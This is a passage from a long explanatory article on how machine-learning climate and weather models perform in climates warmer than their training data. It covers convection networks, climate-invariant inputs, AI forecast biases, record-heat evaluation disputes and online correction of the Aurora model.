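Rasp and colleagues then ran the network inside the global model for five simulated years, after letting the model settle for a year. This "online" test is stricter than an "offline" one, which compares single predictions with stored answers, because each error changes the temperature and humidity that the network receives at the next step. Small errors can therefore push the model into conditions that never occurred in training. In the climate the network was trained on, the simulation stayed stable, reproduced the heaviest rainfall well, and ran about ten times as fast as the original model.

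In this reference climate the sea is 29 °C just north of the equator and 2 °C at high latitudes. Rasp and colleagues warmed the whole ocean in steps of 1 K, up to 4 K, and compared three networks with the original model:

| Training data | Result in the reference climate | Result at +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| One year, reference climate | Close to the original model | Tropical rain belt washed out, large temperature errors |
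| One year, +4 K | Realistic at the equator, failed at the poles | Not the point of the test |
| Half a year of each | Good | Good, and also good at the steps between |

The network trained on both climates had no more records than the others, so the wider range must account for the improvement. It also reproduced the increase in extreme rainfall that comes with warming.

The failures occur where the sea temperatures of the two climates do not overlap. At +4 K the sea ranges from 6 to 33 °C. By the formula Rasp and colleagues used for the sea surface, about a third of the warmer planet, all in the tropics, has water hotter than any in the reference climate. About a quarter of the reference planet, all towards the poles, has water colder than any at +4 K. Together, the two climates cover every temperature from 2 to 33 °C, which includes the ocean's full range at +2 K, 4 to 31 °C. This is why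 the network could handle climates missing from its training data.

Leaving the training range did not always cause failure. In another test, Rasp and colleagues warmed one side of the tropics by up to 3 K and cooled the other. The network that was trained only in the reference climate still gave temperatures within 1 K of the original model's throughout the lower atmosphere, perhaps because most atmospheric columns stayed within the training range.

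Nearly all of the 94 inputs shift together when the ocean warms. The same cloud model generated the training data in both climates, so the relation between a column's state and the effect of its clouds hardly changed. The experiment's design therefore met both conditions for retraining on wider data.

### When a warm climate contains a cooler one

A more recent experiment had a better result with a network trained only on a warm climate. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) used ARP-GEM, a global atmosphere model with continents and realistic sea temperatures. Their network replaces only the parameterization of deep convection, the process behind tall storm clouds, and it learned from the model's conventional scheme instead of a cloud-resolving model. Because that scheme is inactive in about 90% of columns, a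 second network first estimates the probability that deep convection is occurring, and the component returns zero if this is below 50%.

Germain and colleagues trained one version on a year of the present climate and another on a year with the sea 4 K warmer, then ran each for five years in both climates. The version trained on the present climate lost accuracy in the warmer one, while the version trained on the warmer climate did well in both. The warm-trained version's rainfall errors in the present climate were smaller than the present-day version's rainfall errors in the warmer climate.

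Any one climate contains a wide range of temperatures. When the planet warms, conditions now found in the tropics occur at higher latitudes, so a simulation at +4 K still contains columns much like today's tropical ones. Germain and colleagues cite a 2018 study by O'Gorman and Dwyer for this point. However, the hottest columns at +4 K have no counterpart anywhere today.

By the same reasoning, the warm climate should lack today's coldest columns, which are where the 2018 network failed. Several differences in design could explain why this gap did so little harm in 2025. Deep convection is rare in cold air, so the 2025 component usually only has to return zero there, while the 2018 network had to calculate all cloud effects and radiation, even at the poles. A planet with continents and seasons also has cold winters even at +4 K, whereas the sea on the warm aquaplanet was never below 6 °C.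 Germain and colleagues also gave their networks relative humidity, which changes little with warming, as an input. The two studies differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

### Inputs that hardly move

A different approach is to rescale the inputs so that their distributions hardly change when the climate does, for example by using relative humidity. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* for the case where no training data from the warmer climate are available. They trained networks on a simulation 4 K colder than the present and tested them on one 4 K warmer than the present. Hospital analysts use a related idea when they group differently coded versions of one measurement into a single feature.

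To choose the transformations, they measured how far each input's distribution moved between climates with the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\int \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2 dx}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two probability densities. The distance is 0% when they are identical and 100% when they have no values in common. The table gives it for the aquaplanet, between the coldest and the warmest simulation. The heights are pressure levels: 850 hPa is about 1.5 kilometres up, 600 hPa about 4 and 150 hPa about 14.

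| Input | Untransformed | Alternative | Chosen transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity at 600 hPa | 35.1% | Shortfall from saturation: 36.5% | Relative humidity: 8.2% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 64.3% | Difference from surface air: 6.2% | Buoyancy: 14.7% |
| Temperature at 150 hPa | 33.5% | Difference from surface air: 53.7% | Buoyancy: 42.2% |
| Latent heat flux | 14.5% | Divided by humidity: 9.5% | Divided by shortfall from saturation: 9.9% |

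The raw humidity input is specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Its upper limit, saturation, rises almost exponentially with temperature. Near the sea surface, air at 80% of saturation contains about 20 grams of vapour per kilogram at 29 °C and about 25 grams at 33 °C. Relative humidity, the ratio of specific humidity to its saturation value, is 80% in both cases. Subtracting specific humidity from its saturation value doesn't remove the shift, because the difference also grows with warming.

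**Temperature.** An obvious remedy is to subtract the temperature of the air near the surface. This works low down, but around 14 kilometres up the temperature barely changes as the planet warms, so the subtraction introduces a shift that wasn't there before. Beucler and colleagues instead calculate the buoyancy of an imaginary parcel of air that rises from the surface without mixing with its surroundings:

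$$B \approx g\,\frac{T_{\text{parcel}} - T}{T}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $T$ is the temperature of the surrounding air. To find the parcel's temperature, they assume that the parcel is saturated and conserves its total energy from heat, moisture and height. A positive $B$ means that the parcel is lighter than its surroundings and keeps rising, which is closely related to whether storms form. The table shows that buoyancy shifted less than temperature at low altitudes but more at 150 hPa.

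**Latent heat flux** is the energy that evaporation carries from the surface into the air. Warmer seas evaporate more, so Beucler and colleagues divide the flux by the shortfall from saturation just above the surface. The result depends mostly on wind speed and air density. Dividing by humidity instead gave a slightly smaller distance but worse predictions in the warm climate, so a small distance alone doesn't justify choosing a transformation. Dividing by the shortfall works less well over land, where dry ground can limit evaporation.

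The mean squared error of the network with raw inputs was about ten times as large in the tropics of the warm simulation as in the cold tropics. Using relative humidity as an input, with no other changes, cut this error by a factor of five to ten. Using buoyancy as well reduced it further for every output, and using the rescaled flux did so for every output except heating by sunlight. With all three changes, the error was within about 25% of that of a network trained in the warm climate.

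The next table gives mean squared errors over the whole aquaplanet, in squared watts per square metre.

| Model and training climate | Error at −4 K | Error at +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| Network, raw inputs, trained at −4 K | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, transformed inputs, trained at −4 K | 169 | 422 |
| Linear regression, raw inputs, trained at −4 K | 288 | 759 |
| Network, raw inputs, trained at +4 K | 386 | 362 |
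| Network, transformed inputs, trained at +4 K | 199 | 355 |

These figures show the same asymmetry as the convection study. With raw inputs, the network trained in the cold climate had six times the error of the locally trained one when tested at +4 K, while the network trained in the warm climate had about twice the local error at −4 K. Linear regression fitted the training climate less well than the network did but extrapolated much better. Dropout and batch normalization, two standard methods against overfitting, raised the raw-input network's error at +4 K from 2,167 to 3,225.

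Beucler and colleagues ranked the candidate transformations using the step from −4 K to the present climate, so the results at +4 K are a reasonably independent check. Finding the transformations still took some trial and error. When they transformed temperature alone, predictions in the warm climate seemed to get worse, and the benefit appeared only once they also transformed humidity. An engineer who tests transformations one at a time could therefore discard a useful one.

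The transformations are also less reliable against shifts other than warming, such as the changes that continents make to the atmosphere. Beucler and colleagues applied networks trained on the aquaplanet to a simulated Earth with continents, at the same level of warming. In the cold climate, the transformations reduced the error from 1,098 to 297, although a network trained on the cold Earth-like simulation had an error of only 116. In the warm climate, they reduced it only from 1,354 to 1,241. Adding dropout and batch normalization reduced it to 567, slightly worse than the 507 from linear regression on raw inputs.

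Transformed inputs still help when the training data include a warm climate. When Beucler and colleagues trained on both the −4 K and +4 K simulations, networks with transformed inputs had lower errors than networks with raw inputs in about 95% of comparisons.

All of these tests were offline. The convection study tested relative humidity online, leaving the other inputs unchanged. Germain and colleagues found that the typical rainfall error of their present-day network rose from 0.651 millimetres per day in the present climate to 0.976 at +4 K. Using relative humidity as the humidity input lowered the +4 K error to 0.845, which removes about 40% of the increase. It also lowered the error in heat radiated to space from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre. But the pattern of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere got worse, possibly because the simulation produced too much liquid water in its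 clouds. Relative humidity therefore helped in a running model, but much less than in the offline tests on the aquaplanet.

### Learning the transformation from data

*CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) replaced the hand-made transformations with ones that a network learns. The method needs labelled records from the present climate, but from the warmer one it needs only inputs (the temperature and humidity of columns), not outcomes (what the clouds in them do).

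An encoder converts the temperature and water content at each height into three numbers. A decoder tries to reconstruct the original values from all three, while a separate predictor estimates the effect of the clouds from only two of them. The third number is free to differ between climates. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three errors:

$$(1 - \lambda_{\text{pred}} - \lambda_{\text{align}})\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_{\text{pred}}\,L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_{\text{align}}\,D$$

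The prediction error $L_{\text{prediction}}$ uses only records from the present climate. $D$ measures the earth mover's distance between the encoded values from the two climates. For a single quantity, this is the average gap between values of equal rank in the two samples. The samples 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 5 have gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so their distance is 4/3.

Minimizing $D$ alone would be useless, because an encoder that always returned the same number would make the two climates match perfectly. Minimizing the reconstruction and prediction errors as well discourages this, because they are smaller when the encoding retains information. Liu and O'Gorman also set $\lambda_{\text{align}}$ to the largest value at which the encoded numbers still varied enough.

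They compared the method with raw inputs and with relative humidity plus buoyancy, measuring skill by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. These are averages over five kinds of output:

| Inputs | Present climate | +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
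| Learned (CERA) | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The learned version's lead at +4 K depends on the task. When Liu and O'Gorman added radiation and predicted the same combined quantities as Beucler and colleagues had, the learned and hand-made inputs performed about equally well at +4 K, and the hand-made inputs gave more consistent results across random initializations. When they left out $D$, the encoder still beat raw inputs at +4 K, but by a smaller margin and with more variation between runs.

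At +4 K, models given raw inputs predicted far too many extreme rainfall events, and models given hand-made inputs predicted too little rain at almost every intensity. Models given learned inputs matched the frequency of the most extreme events, above 300 millimetres per day, but predicted too few events between 40 and 300 millimetres per day. They also became less accurate in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere.

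The hand-made inputs may have led to too little rain because making two climates look alike can remove information that affects the outcome. For example, columns with the same relative humidity contain more water in a warmer climate. Dropping the share of air-conditioned homes involved the same trade-off, improving overlap but changing the relation between inputs and outcome. Liu and O'Gorman mention this loss of information as a risk of hand-made inputs, and a learned encoder can have the same problem. Their distance $D$ also compares the encoded values one at a time, so combinations of values could still differ between climates.

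The choice between the methods depends partly on the modeller's expertise and data. Hand-made inputs require physical insight but no data from the warm climate. Learned inputs require less expertise but need a sample of warm columns, which could come from a climate simulation or from observations adjusted for the expected warming. Liu and O'Gorman tested their method only offline, so it is unclear whether its advantage would hold in a running climate model.

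### When the training data are the observed past

NeuralGCM, a model developed mainly at Google, combines a conventional solver for large-scale air movement with a neural network for clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) trained both parts together on forecasts of a few days, using data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. As with weather models trained on observed history, the training data don't include future climates.

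The tests of warmer climates used historical sea temperatures raised by 1, 2 or 4 K, with eight 34-year simulations started at each level. Six remained stable at +1 K, six at +2 K and four at +4 K. These counts are weak evidence of how warming affects stability, since only 22 of 37 simulations with unmodified historical sea temperatures remained stable for 40 years.

At +1 K and +2 K, the atmosphere's temperature pattern broadly agreed with that of CESM, a conventional climate model, but the tropical winds changed in the opposite direction. At +4 K the response looked very different, and Kochkov and colleagues judged it unrealistic. After 34 years at +1 K, the simulated temperature had also drifted about 0.25 K from the unwarmed run's temperature plus 1 K, and the drift was largest at +4 K. These results describe the 2023 version. Kochkov and colleagues expected that a remedy would probably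 need both simulated data from warmer climates and conventional physics for processes such as radiation, and that climate-invariant inputs could also help.

### Errors in the simulated future

Simulated data provide the missing range, but the relation they contain is only as accurate as the simulation. Even cloud-resolving models represent turbulence and the formation of droplets and ice with approximate formulas that modellers have to tune. If a simulation produces too little rain at +4 K, a network trained on it will learn to do the same and still score well when tested against that simulation. Liu and O'Gorman point out that observations offer little help in checking such simulations. The engineer who borrowed records from a hotter region with more air conditioners had a similar problem, but could check the forecast on the first hot day.

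Mistakes are also harder to correct after training than in a conventional scheme. Rasp and colleagues noted that their method left no way to tune the trained network, and they proposed letting it keep learning alongside a cloud-resolving model as the simulation runs. Learning directly from observations would avoid the errors in simulated data, but observations are sparse and often measure the relevant quantities only indirectly.

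The experiments also simplify the cause of the warming by raising the sea temperature directly, whereas real warming comes from carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. More carbon dioxide changes how an atmospheric column gains and loses heat by radiation, even if its temperature and humidity stay the same. For a network that calculates radiation without carbon dioxide as an input, this is a relation shift, and more warm data at the old carbon dioxide level would not correct it. The modeller would have to add carbon dioxide as an input and run training simulations at several concentrations.

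Warming of 4 K is a severe test, and a component used for near-term projections would face a smaller shift. Liu and O'Gorman suggest training on recent decades and using climate-invariant inputs to handle the modest warming of the next few decades.

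## AI weather forecasts in a climate warmer than their training data

The warming of recent decades is small beside the 4 K of the cloud experiments, but it already affects AI weather models, which forecast the coming days from patterns in past weather. Pangu-Weather from Huawei, FourCastNet from Nvidia and Aurora from Microsoft all work in roughly the same way. The model receives the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure on a global grid, at several heights, and estimates how they will change over the next few hours. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write this step as

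$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \dots)$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the atmosphere at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $f_\theta$ is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. To forecast nine days ahead in six-hour steps, the model applies the rule 36 times, each time to its own latest output. Developers choose the weights that give the smallest error on past sequences from ERA5, the same reconstruction of past weather that NeuralGCM learned from.

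The training data usually start in 1979, when satellite observations made the reconstruction more reliable. Pangu-Weather was trained on the years 1979 to 2017 and FourCastNet on 1979 to 2015, so their average training years are 1998 and 1997. A forecast for 2023 is therefore for weather about 25 years later than the average training year. The old and new climates overlap a great deal, since warm winters also occurred in the 1990s, but most of the training years were cooler than the present, and all of them count equally in training.

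### Forecasts that resemble older winters

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, measured the effect over five northern winters, from December 2020 to February 2025, that were not in either model's training data. They compared the forecast air temperature two metres above the ground with ERA5, over all land except Antarctica and Greenland. The table gives forecast minus ERA5, so negative numbers mean the forecast was too cold.

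| Forecasts compared | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2 days ahead | −0.35 K | −0.26 K |
| All, 9 days ahead | −0.45 K | −0.07 K |
| Hottest tenth, 9 days ahead | −0.91 K | −0.34 K |
| Coldest tenth, 9 days ahead | about 0 | +0.12 K |

Both models did worst in hot weather. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the models had too few hot examples to learn from and pulled hot forecasts towards the training average. Temperatures low enough to fall in the coldest tenth of 2020–2025 are two to three times as common in the training data as temperatures high enough to fall in the hottest tenth.

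Pangu-Weather's figures fit this account less well. A pull towards the old climate should build up with every forecast step, but the model's average bias shrank between day two and day nine. The forecasts also started from the American weather service's estimate of current conditions instead of ERA5, so differences between the two estimates may explain part of the day-two bias.

Landsberg and Barnes also searched ERA5 for the five-year period whose winters best matched the forecasts. The best match was 15 to 20 years earlier for both models, and 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. This lag is a rougher measure than the bias. Land has warmed by roughly 0.3 K per decade, so FourCastNet's bias of 0.45 K corresponds to about 15 years of warming, but Pangu-Weather's 0.07 K corresponds to only two or three. Regional biases of opposite sign partly cancel in Pangu-Weather's average.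 The search also can't return a period later than the forecasts, so any regional error, warm or cold, tends to lengthen the lag.

### Why adding carbon dioxide was not enough

An engineer who suspects that a model is missing a variable, such as the share of air-conditioned homes, can add it. ACE2, a climate model from the Allen Institute for AI, receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input and can simulate decades of weather. Landsberg and Barnes ran five ACE2 simulations from 1940 to 2020 and examined the winters of 1996 to 2010, which ACE2's developers had left out of the training data. The simulated winters were still 0.35 K too cold over land. They resembled real winters from 15 to 20 years earlier, or about 30 years earlier in the eastern United States.

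ACE2's training data covered 1940 to 1995 and most of 2011 to 2022, so they included carbon dioxide levels both below and above those of the test period. Extrapolation beyond the training range therefore can't easily explain this result. But 56 of the 67 training years came before 1996, and the average training year was about 1975. The bias was largest where the climate had changed most: in winter, over North America, Europe and Russia, and on the coldest days, which had warmed faster than the hottest ones. A model whose predictions fell between the old climate and the new one would produce this pattern.

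Landsberg and Barnes conclude that including carbon dioxide as an input does not by itself remove the influence of the training period, but their test does not establish why. One plausible reason is that carbon dioxide hardly affects the weather six hours ahead. A model trained on six-hour steps can therefore reach almost the same training error without using it, but small errors at each step can accumulate over decades. The historical record also contains only one path of carbon dioxide, which rose together with ocean temperatures and other influences on climate, so the training data give little evidence about the effect of each on its own.

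### Ten-day forecasts for 1955 and 2049

A larger shift did little harm to short forecasts. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested Pangu-Weather, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They started a ten-day forecast on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The weather of 2049 came from a physical climate simulation. The year 1955 was about 1.4 K colder than 2023, and 2049 was about 1.5 K warmer.

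All three models gave useful forecasts in all three years. Their typical temperature error in 2049 was about the same as in 2023, though it was larger in 1955. The average global temperature nevertheless drifted during the ten days, at these approximate rates in kelvin per day:

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.03 | 0 | −0.04 |
| GraphCast | +0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

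AIFS warmed in the cold year and cooled in the warm year, 2049, which is consistent with a drift back towards its training climate. Pangu-Weather cooled in every year, so some of its cold bias must have another cause. Subtracting its usual cooling of 0.03 K per day leaves an extra 0.04 K per day in 2049, the same as for AIFS. GraphCast showed no change in global average temperature in 2049, but only because its cooling over land and warming over the tropical oceans cancelled out.

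The forecasts stay useful because each one starts from the current weather, which already contains the warming. In AIFS forecasts for 2049, the temperature fell by about 0.4 K over ten days, but the next forecast started from the correct temperature. A climate simulation runs for decades without being restarted this way.

Some of the drift comes from missing inputs. All three models' forecasts for 2049 cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost much of its sea ice. The models represent only the atmosphere, so their forecasts drifted towards the temperatures they had learned for an ice-covered sea. This is a relation shift caused by a missing variable, like the one between regions with different numbers of air conditioners.

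The 2049 results may overstate the accuracy of AIFS and GraphCast, because the simulation used a version of the European Centre's physical weather model, and the developers of both AI models had fine-tuned them on data from that model. Nobody can check the simulated weather of 2049 against observations, either.

### The dispute over record heat

If the bias is largest in hot weather, heat beyond all previous records should be even harder to predict. In early work on this question, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution physical forecast. The AI models predicted too few records of heat, cold and wind, and the records they did predict were too mild. They underestimated a record more when it broke the previous one by more. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond the record*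 that Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that AI weather models have a structural limit on extrapolation.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reported the opposite ranking for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, using different AI models and different scores. They tested WeatherGen (an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast) and WeatherNext 2. Each produces an ensemble, a set of several dozen alternative forecasts whose spread expresses the uncertainty. They compared these with the 50-member ensemble from the European Centre's physical model. They tested forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead, and counted as a record any value above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

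The main measure for forecasts of whether a record would be set was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is set and 0 if it isn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is set and 0.09 otherwise, and lower scores are better. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

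Weather services rarely issue raw physical forecasts, so Wessel and colleagues also adjusted the physical ensemble's average and spread using its past errors. This simple correction cut the share of completely missed records to 9–16%, but it lowered the Brier score by only 14%. After the correction, the ensemble predicted almost 40% more records than occurred.

#### Averages, single runs and ensembles

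The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested produce one forecast each, and developers usually train such models to minimize squared error. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and that the record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 39 °C. Even a model that minimizes this error perfectly would never predict a record in such cases, although the temperature would break the record half the time, and the forecast would then be 3 °C too low. An ensemble with half its members at each temperature would give the correct probability of a record.

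Scoring only the days that broke records creates another problem, called the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who always predicts 42 °C makes no error on those days, and the false alarms on other days don't count. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora with HRES on the same records from 2022. HRES tended to do best when only record days counted. The AI models generally did better on scores that cover all days but emphasize values beyond the record. Those scores aren't neutral either, since one of them penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

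The averaging argument explains why the AI models predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain HRES's smaller errors on record days. In the example, a single run that landed on 36 °C or 42 °C at random would predict the right number of records. But on record days it would be correct half the time and 6 °C too low the other half, for a mean squared error of 18, compared with 9 for the average forecast. HRES must therefore differ from a random run. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the physical ensemble's average in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random run would be above it about half the time.

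HRES could forecast too much heat, which would not be penalized on record days, or its finer grid could provide extra information. The AI models could also forecast below the true average in unfamiliar heat, which would be a failure to extrapolate. Errors on record days alone can't distinguish these explanations. Biegert and colleagues found that the models differed mainly in calibration, meaning how well the forecast values matched what then happened, and less in how well they told dangerous days from ordinary ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this finding. After the same statistical recalibration of every model, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

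#### Records and the edge of the training data

A value above the 1979–2017 maximum may not be new to the model. The version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021, which may include a hotter day at the same place. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only values beyond the 1979–2021 record. They also raised the threshold in steps to test whether the AI models lost their advantage at more extreme values.

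| Study | AI forecasts | Physical rival | Ahead on record heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Single: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | HRES | HRES |
| Biegert and colleagues | Single: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora | HRES | Depends on the score |
| Wessel and colleagues | Ensembles: WeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 | Ensemble | AI |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini | Ensemble | AI |

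Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles forecast heat and cold records better than the physical ensemble at almost every threshold and lead time from two to ten days. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin above the previous record, partly because the physical ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank at higher thresholds and longer lead times. The heat result is strong evidence that AI forecasts do not generally fail when temperatures exceed the local record. It is weaker evidence that the models can extrapolate beyond all their training data, because a record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both.

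The ranking also depends on which estimate of the actual weather one uses. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the European Centre's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Their main results used the operational analysis. With ERA5 as the reference, the physical ensemble gave better record probabilities than the AI models 72 hours ahead and worse ones 84 hours ahead. They also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models' Brier scores for records were 7–19% lower (better) than the physical ensemble's at these two lead times. The current AI ensembles therefore probably forecast record heat at least as well as the physical one, although both new studies cover only 2022.

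### Correcting a model while it runs

Forecasters learn the outcome of a short forecast within hours, which makes weather well suited to online adaptation. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Aurora model on ERA5 for 1959 to 1968. They then ran it through the years 1969 to 2022 in order, and corrected it using only outcomes that were already known at each point. Their method starts by dividing the forecast error for one variable at one place into three parts:

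$$e_t = b_t + d_t(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

The persistent part $b_t$ changes slowly. For example, forecasts for one region may be too cold for weeks. The part $d_t(x_t)$ depends on the current weather $x_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the method can't predict. These parts need different corrections.

**Weather-dependent errors.** Adjusting all of Aurora's weights after every forecast would be expensive and could damage what it has learned. Xiong and colleagues therefore leave the original weights $W$ fixed and add a small correction to selected layers near the model's output:

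$$\text{output} = W h + U A V^{\top} h$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input. The matrix $V$ extracts 128 combinations of the input values, the small matrix $A$ converts them into 128 correction values, and $U$ spreads these over the layer's output. Only $A$ changes during use, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 16,384 numbers to adjust instead of a million.

Xiong and colleagues used the 1959–1968 data to calculate how strongly the forecast error responded to changes in each weight, and chose the input combinations accordingly. In the later of these layers, 128 combinations typically captured about 97% of this sensitivity. Choosing them this way lowered the average squared error by only 2% compared with 128 random combinations. The learning rate, which sets the speed of the updates, mattered far more. Raising it to two and a half times the default more than doubled the error.

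**Persistent errors.** For each variable and place, the method also keeps a running average of the errors that remain after the first correction:

$$b_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,b_t + \alpha\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the latest remaining error. The rate $\alpha$ is about 0.094 per day, which gives the average a half-life of seven days. If forecasts for a region suddenly become 0.5 K too cold and stay that way, the memory reaches 0.25 K after one week and 0.375 K after two. Half-lives of one day and of 30 or 90 days gave larger errors overall, because a short memory follows passing weather and a long one reacts too slowly. Weather services have long corrected temperature forecasts with recent errors, sometimes using a Kalman filter, which also adjusts the size of each correction.

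A gate $q$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the running average of past errors to add to each variable's forecast, because the average helps only when errors persist. The gate starts at 0.5 and rises when forecasts with the full average added have been more accurate than forecasts without it. For example, if the scaled losses are 0.2 with the average and 0.4 without it, $q$ goes from 0.5 to 0.55. Over the decades, $q$ rose towards 1 for temperature near the ground and stayed below 0.5 for wind.

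Xiong and colleagues prove that such a gate can do almost as well as the better of two fixed policies, always using the memory or never using it. With the best gate speed for a run of this length, the theorem limits the average shortfall to about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the much faster speed they used, the bound is 0.125, so the support for the gate comes mainly from its performance in the experiment.

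#### Fifty-four years of forecasts

The table gives the mean squared error of six-hour forecasts over the whole period. The strongest of the six published alternatives was δ-Adapter, which also corrects a fixed forecasting model. "Memory alone" is the original model plus a running average of its errors. Units differ between rows.

| Variable | Uncorrected Aurora | δ-Adapter | Memory alone | Full method |
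|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 metres | 0.327 | 0.310 | 0.258 | 0.252 |
| Geopotential at 500 hPa | 1,410 | 676 | 623 | 582 |
| Sea-level pressure | 1,203 | 1,089 | 1,016 | 977 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| East–west wind at 10 metres | 0.1406 | 0.1396 | 0.1434 | 0.1385 |

The full method reduced the squared error for near-ground temperature by 23% relative to the uncorrected model. The memory alone achieved more than 90% of that reduction, and it beat δ-Adapter on the first three variables. The memory made wind forecasts worse, and the full method improved them by only 1.5%. The full method's squared error was 4.17% lower than δ-Adapter's across all 69 variables and lead times from six hours to three days.

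#### How much the short training period matters

These gains are probably larger than a current weather model would get. Pangu-Weather was trained on 39 years of data, while this version of Aurora was trained on ten, all from before most of the recent warming. With so little training data, the original model may have large errors that later data could correct even in a stable climate.

The results over time support this. The uncorrected model's squared error for temperature near the ground rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 K² over the 54 years, while the corrected model's stayed near 0.25. The gap was already about 0.05 in the earliest test years, when the climate had hardly changed, and it grew to about 0.12. Roughly two-fifths of the correction's final benefit may therefore have little to do with later warming. The rest emerged as the climate moved away from its 1959–1968 state. Errors were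 also larger in years whose temperatures differed more from that decade's, with a correlation of 0.84. But ERA5 draws on many more observations in later decades, which could also change the errors of a model trained on the early ones.

All these comparisons start from the same model, trained on ten years of data, so they don't show how much a model trained on forty recent years would gain. They also don't include full retraining every few years. The original training took 576 GPU hours, while adapting the model over all 54 years took 57. Retraining once a decade would have been practical at this scale, though the higher-resolution models that weather services use would need more computing time.

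Recent errors are also least informative about unusual weather. Nine days ahead, FourCastNet's forecasts were 0.45 K too cold on average and 0.91 K too cold in the hottest tenth. A memory of recent errors that removed the average bias would still leave forecasts in the hottest tenth about 0.46 K too cold, and each error would be available only nine days after the forecast was made. The weather-dependent correction could in principle help with hot days, but it also has to be fitted to recent outcomes, and there are no earlier examples of a first record heatwave.

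### No archive of future weather

As the climate warms, retraining with each new year of data slows the growth of the lag but does not stop it. If the training data always start in 1979 and end in year $T$, the average training year is $(T-1979)/2$ years before the end, which is 19 years for 2017 and 23 for 2025. Each additional year of data moves the average forward by only half a year. Leaving out the early decades would shorten the lag, but the model would have fewer examples of rare weather.

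The convection network trained on a warm climate also worked in a cooler one, but weather archives contain data only from the cooler climate. Records from other regions can include temperatures London has never had, but they can't include temperatures that would be new to the hottest places on Earth, or today's weather patterns over an ocean that has lost its sea ice. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues conclude that it appears infeasible to learn from observations alone how the climate responds to unobserved conditions.

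Landsberg and Barnes point to simulated warm climates and climate-invariant inputs as possible remedies. A forecast for next week depends less on them because it starts from observed temperatures and its errors soon become known. A projection for 2080 has no observed starting state from that decade, and no one can correct its errors until then.

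## A hospital that replaced its records system in 2008

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched its intensive care units from CareVue, a records system made by Philips, to a competing product called MetaVision. Both systems store every bedside measurement under a numeric item code, but the codes differ. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. A software change like this can replace a model's inputs entirely, whereas warming changes the values of a weather model's inputs.

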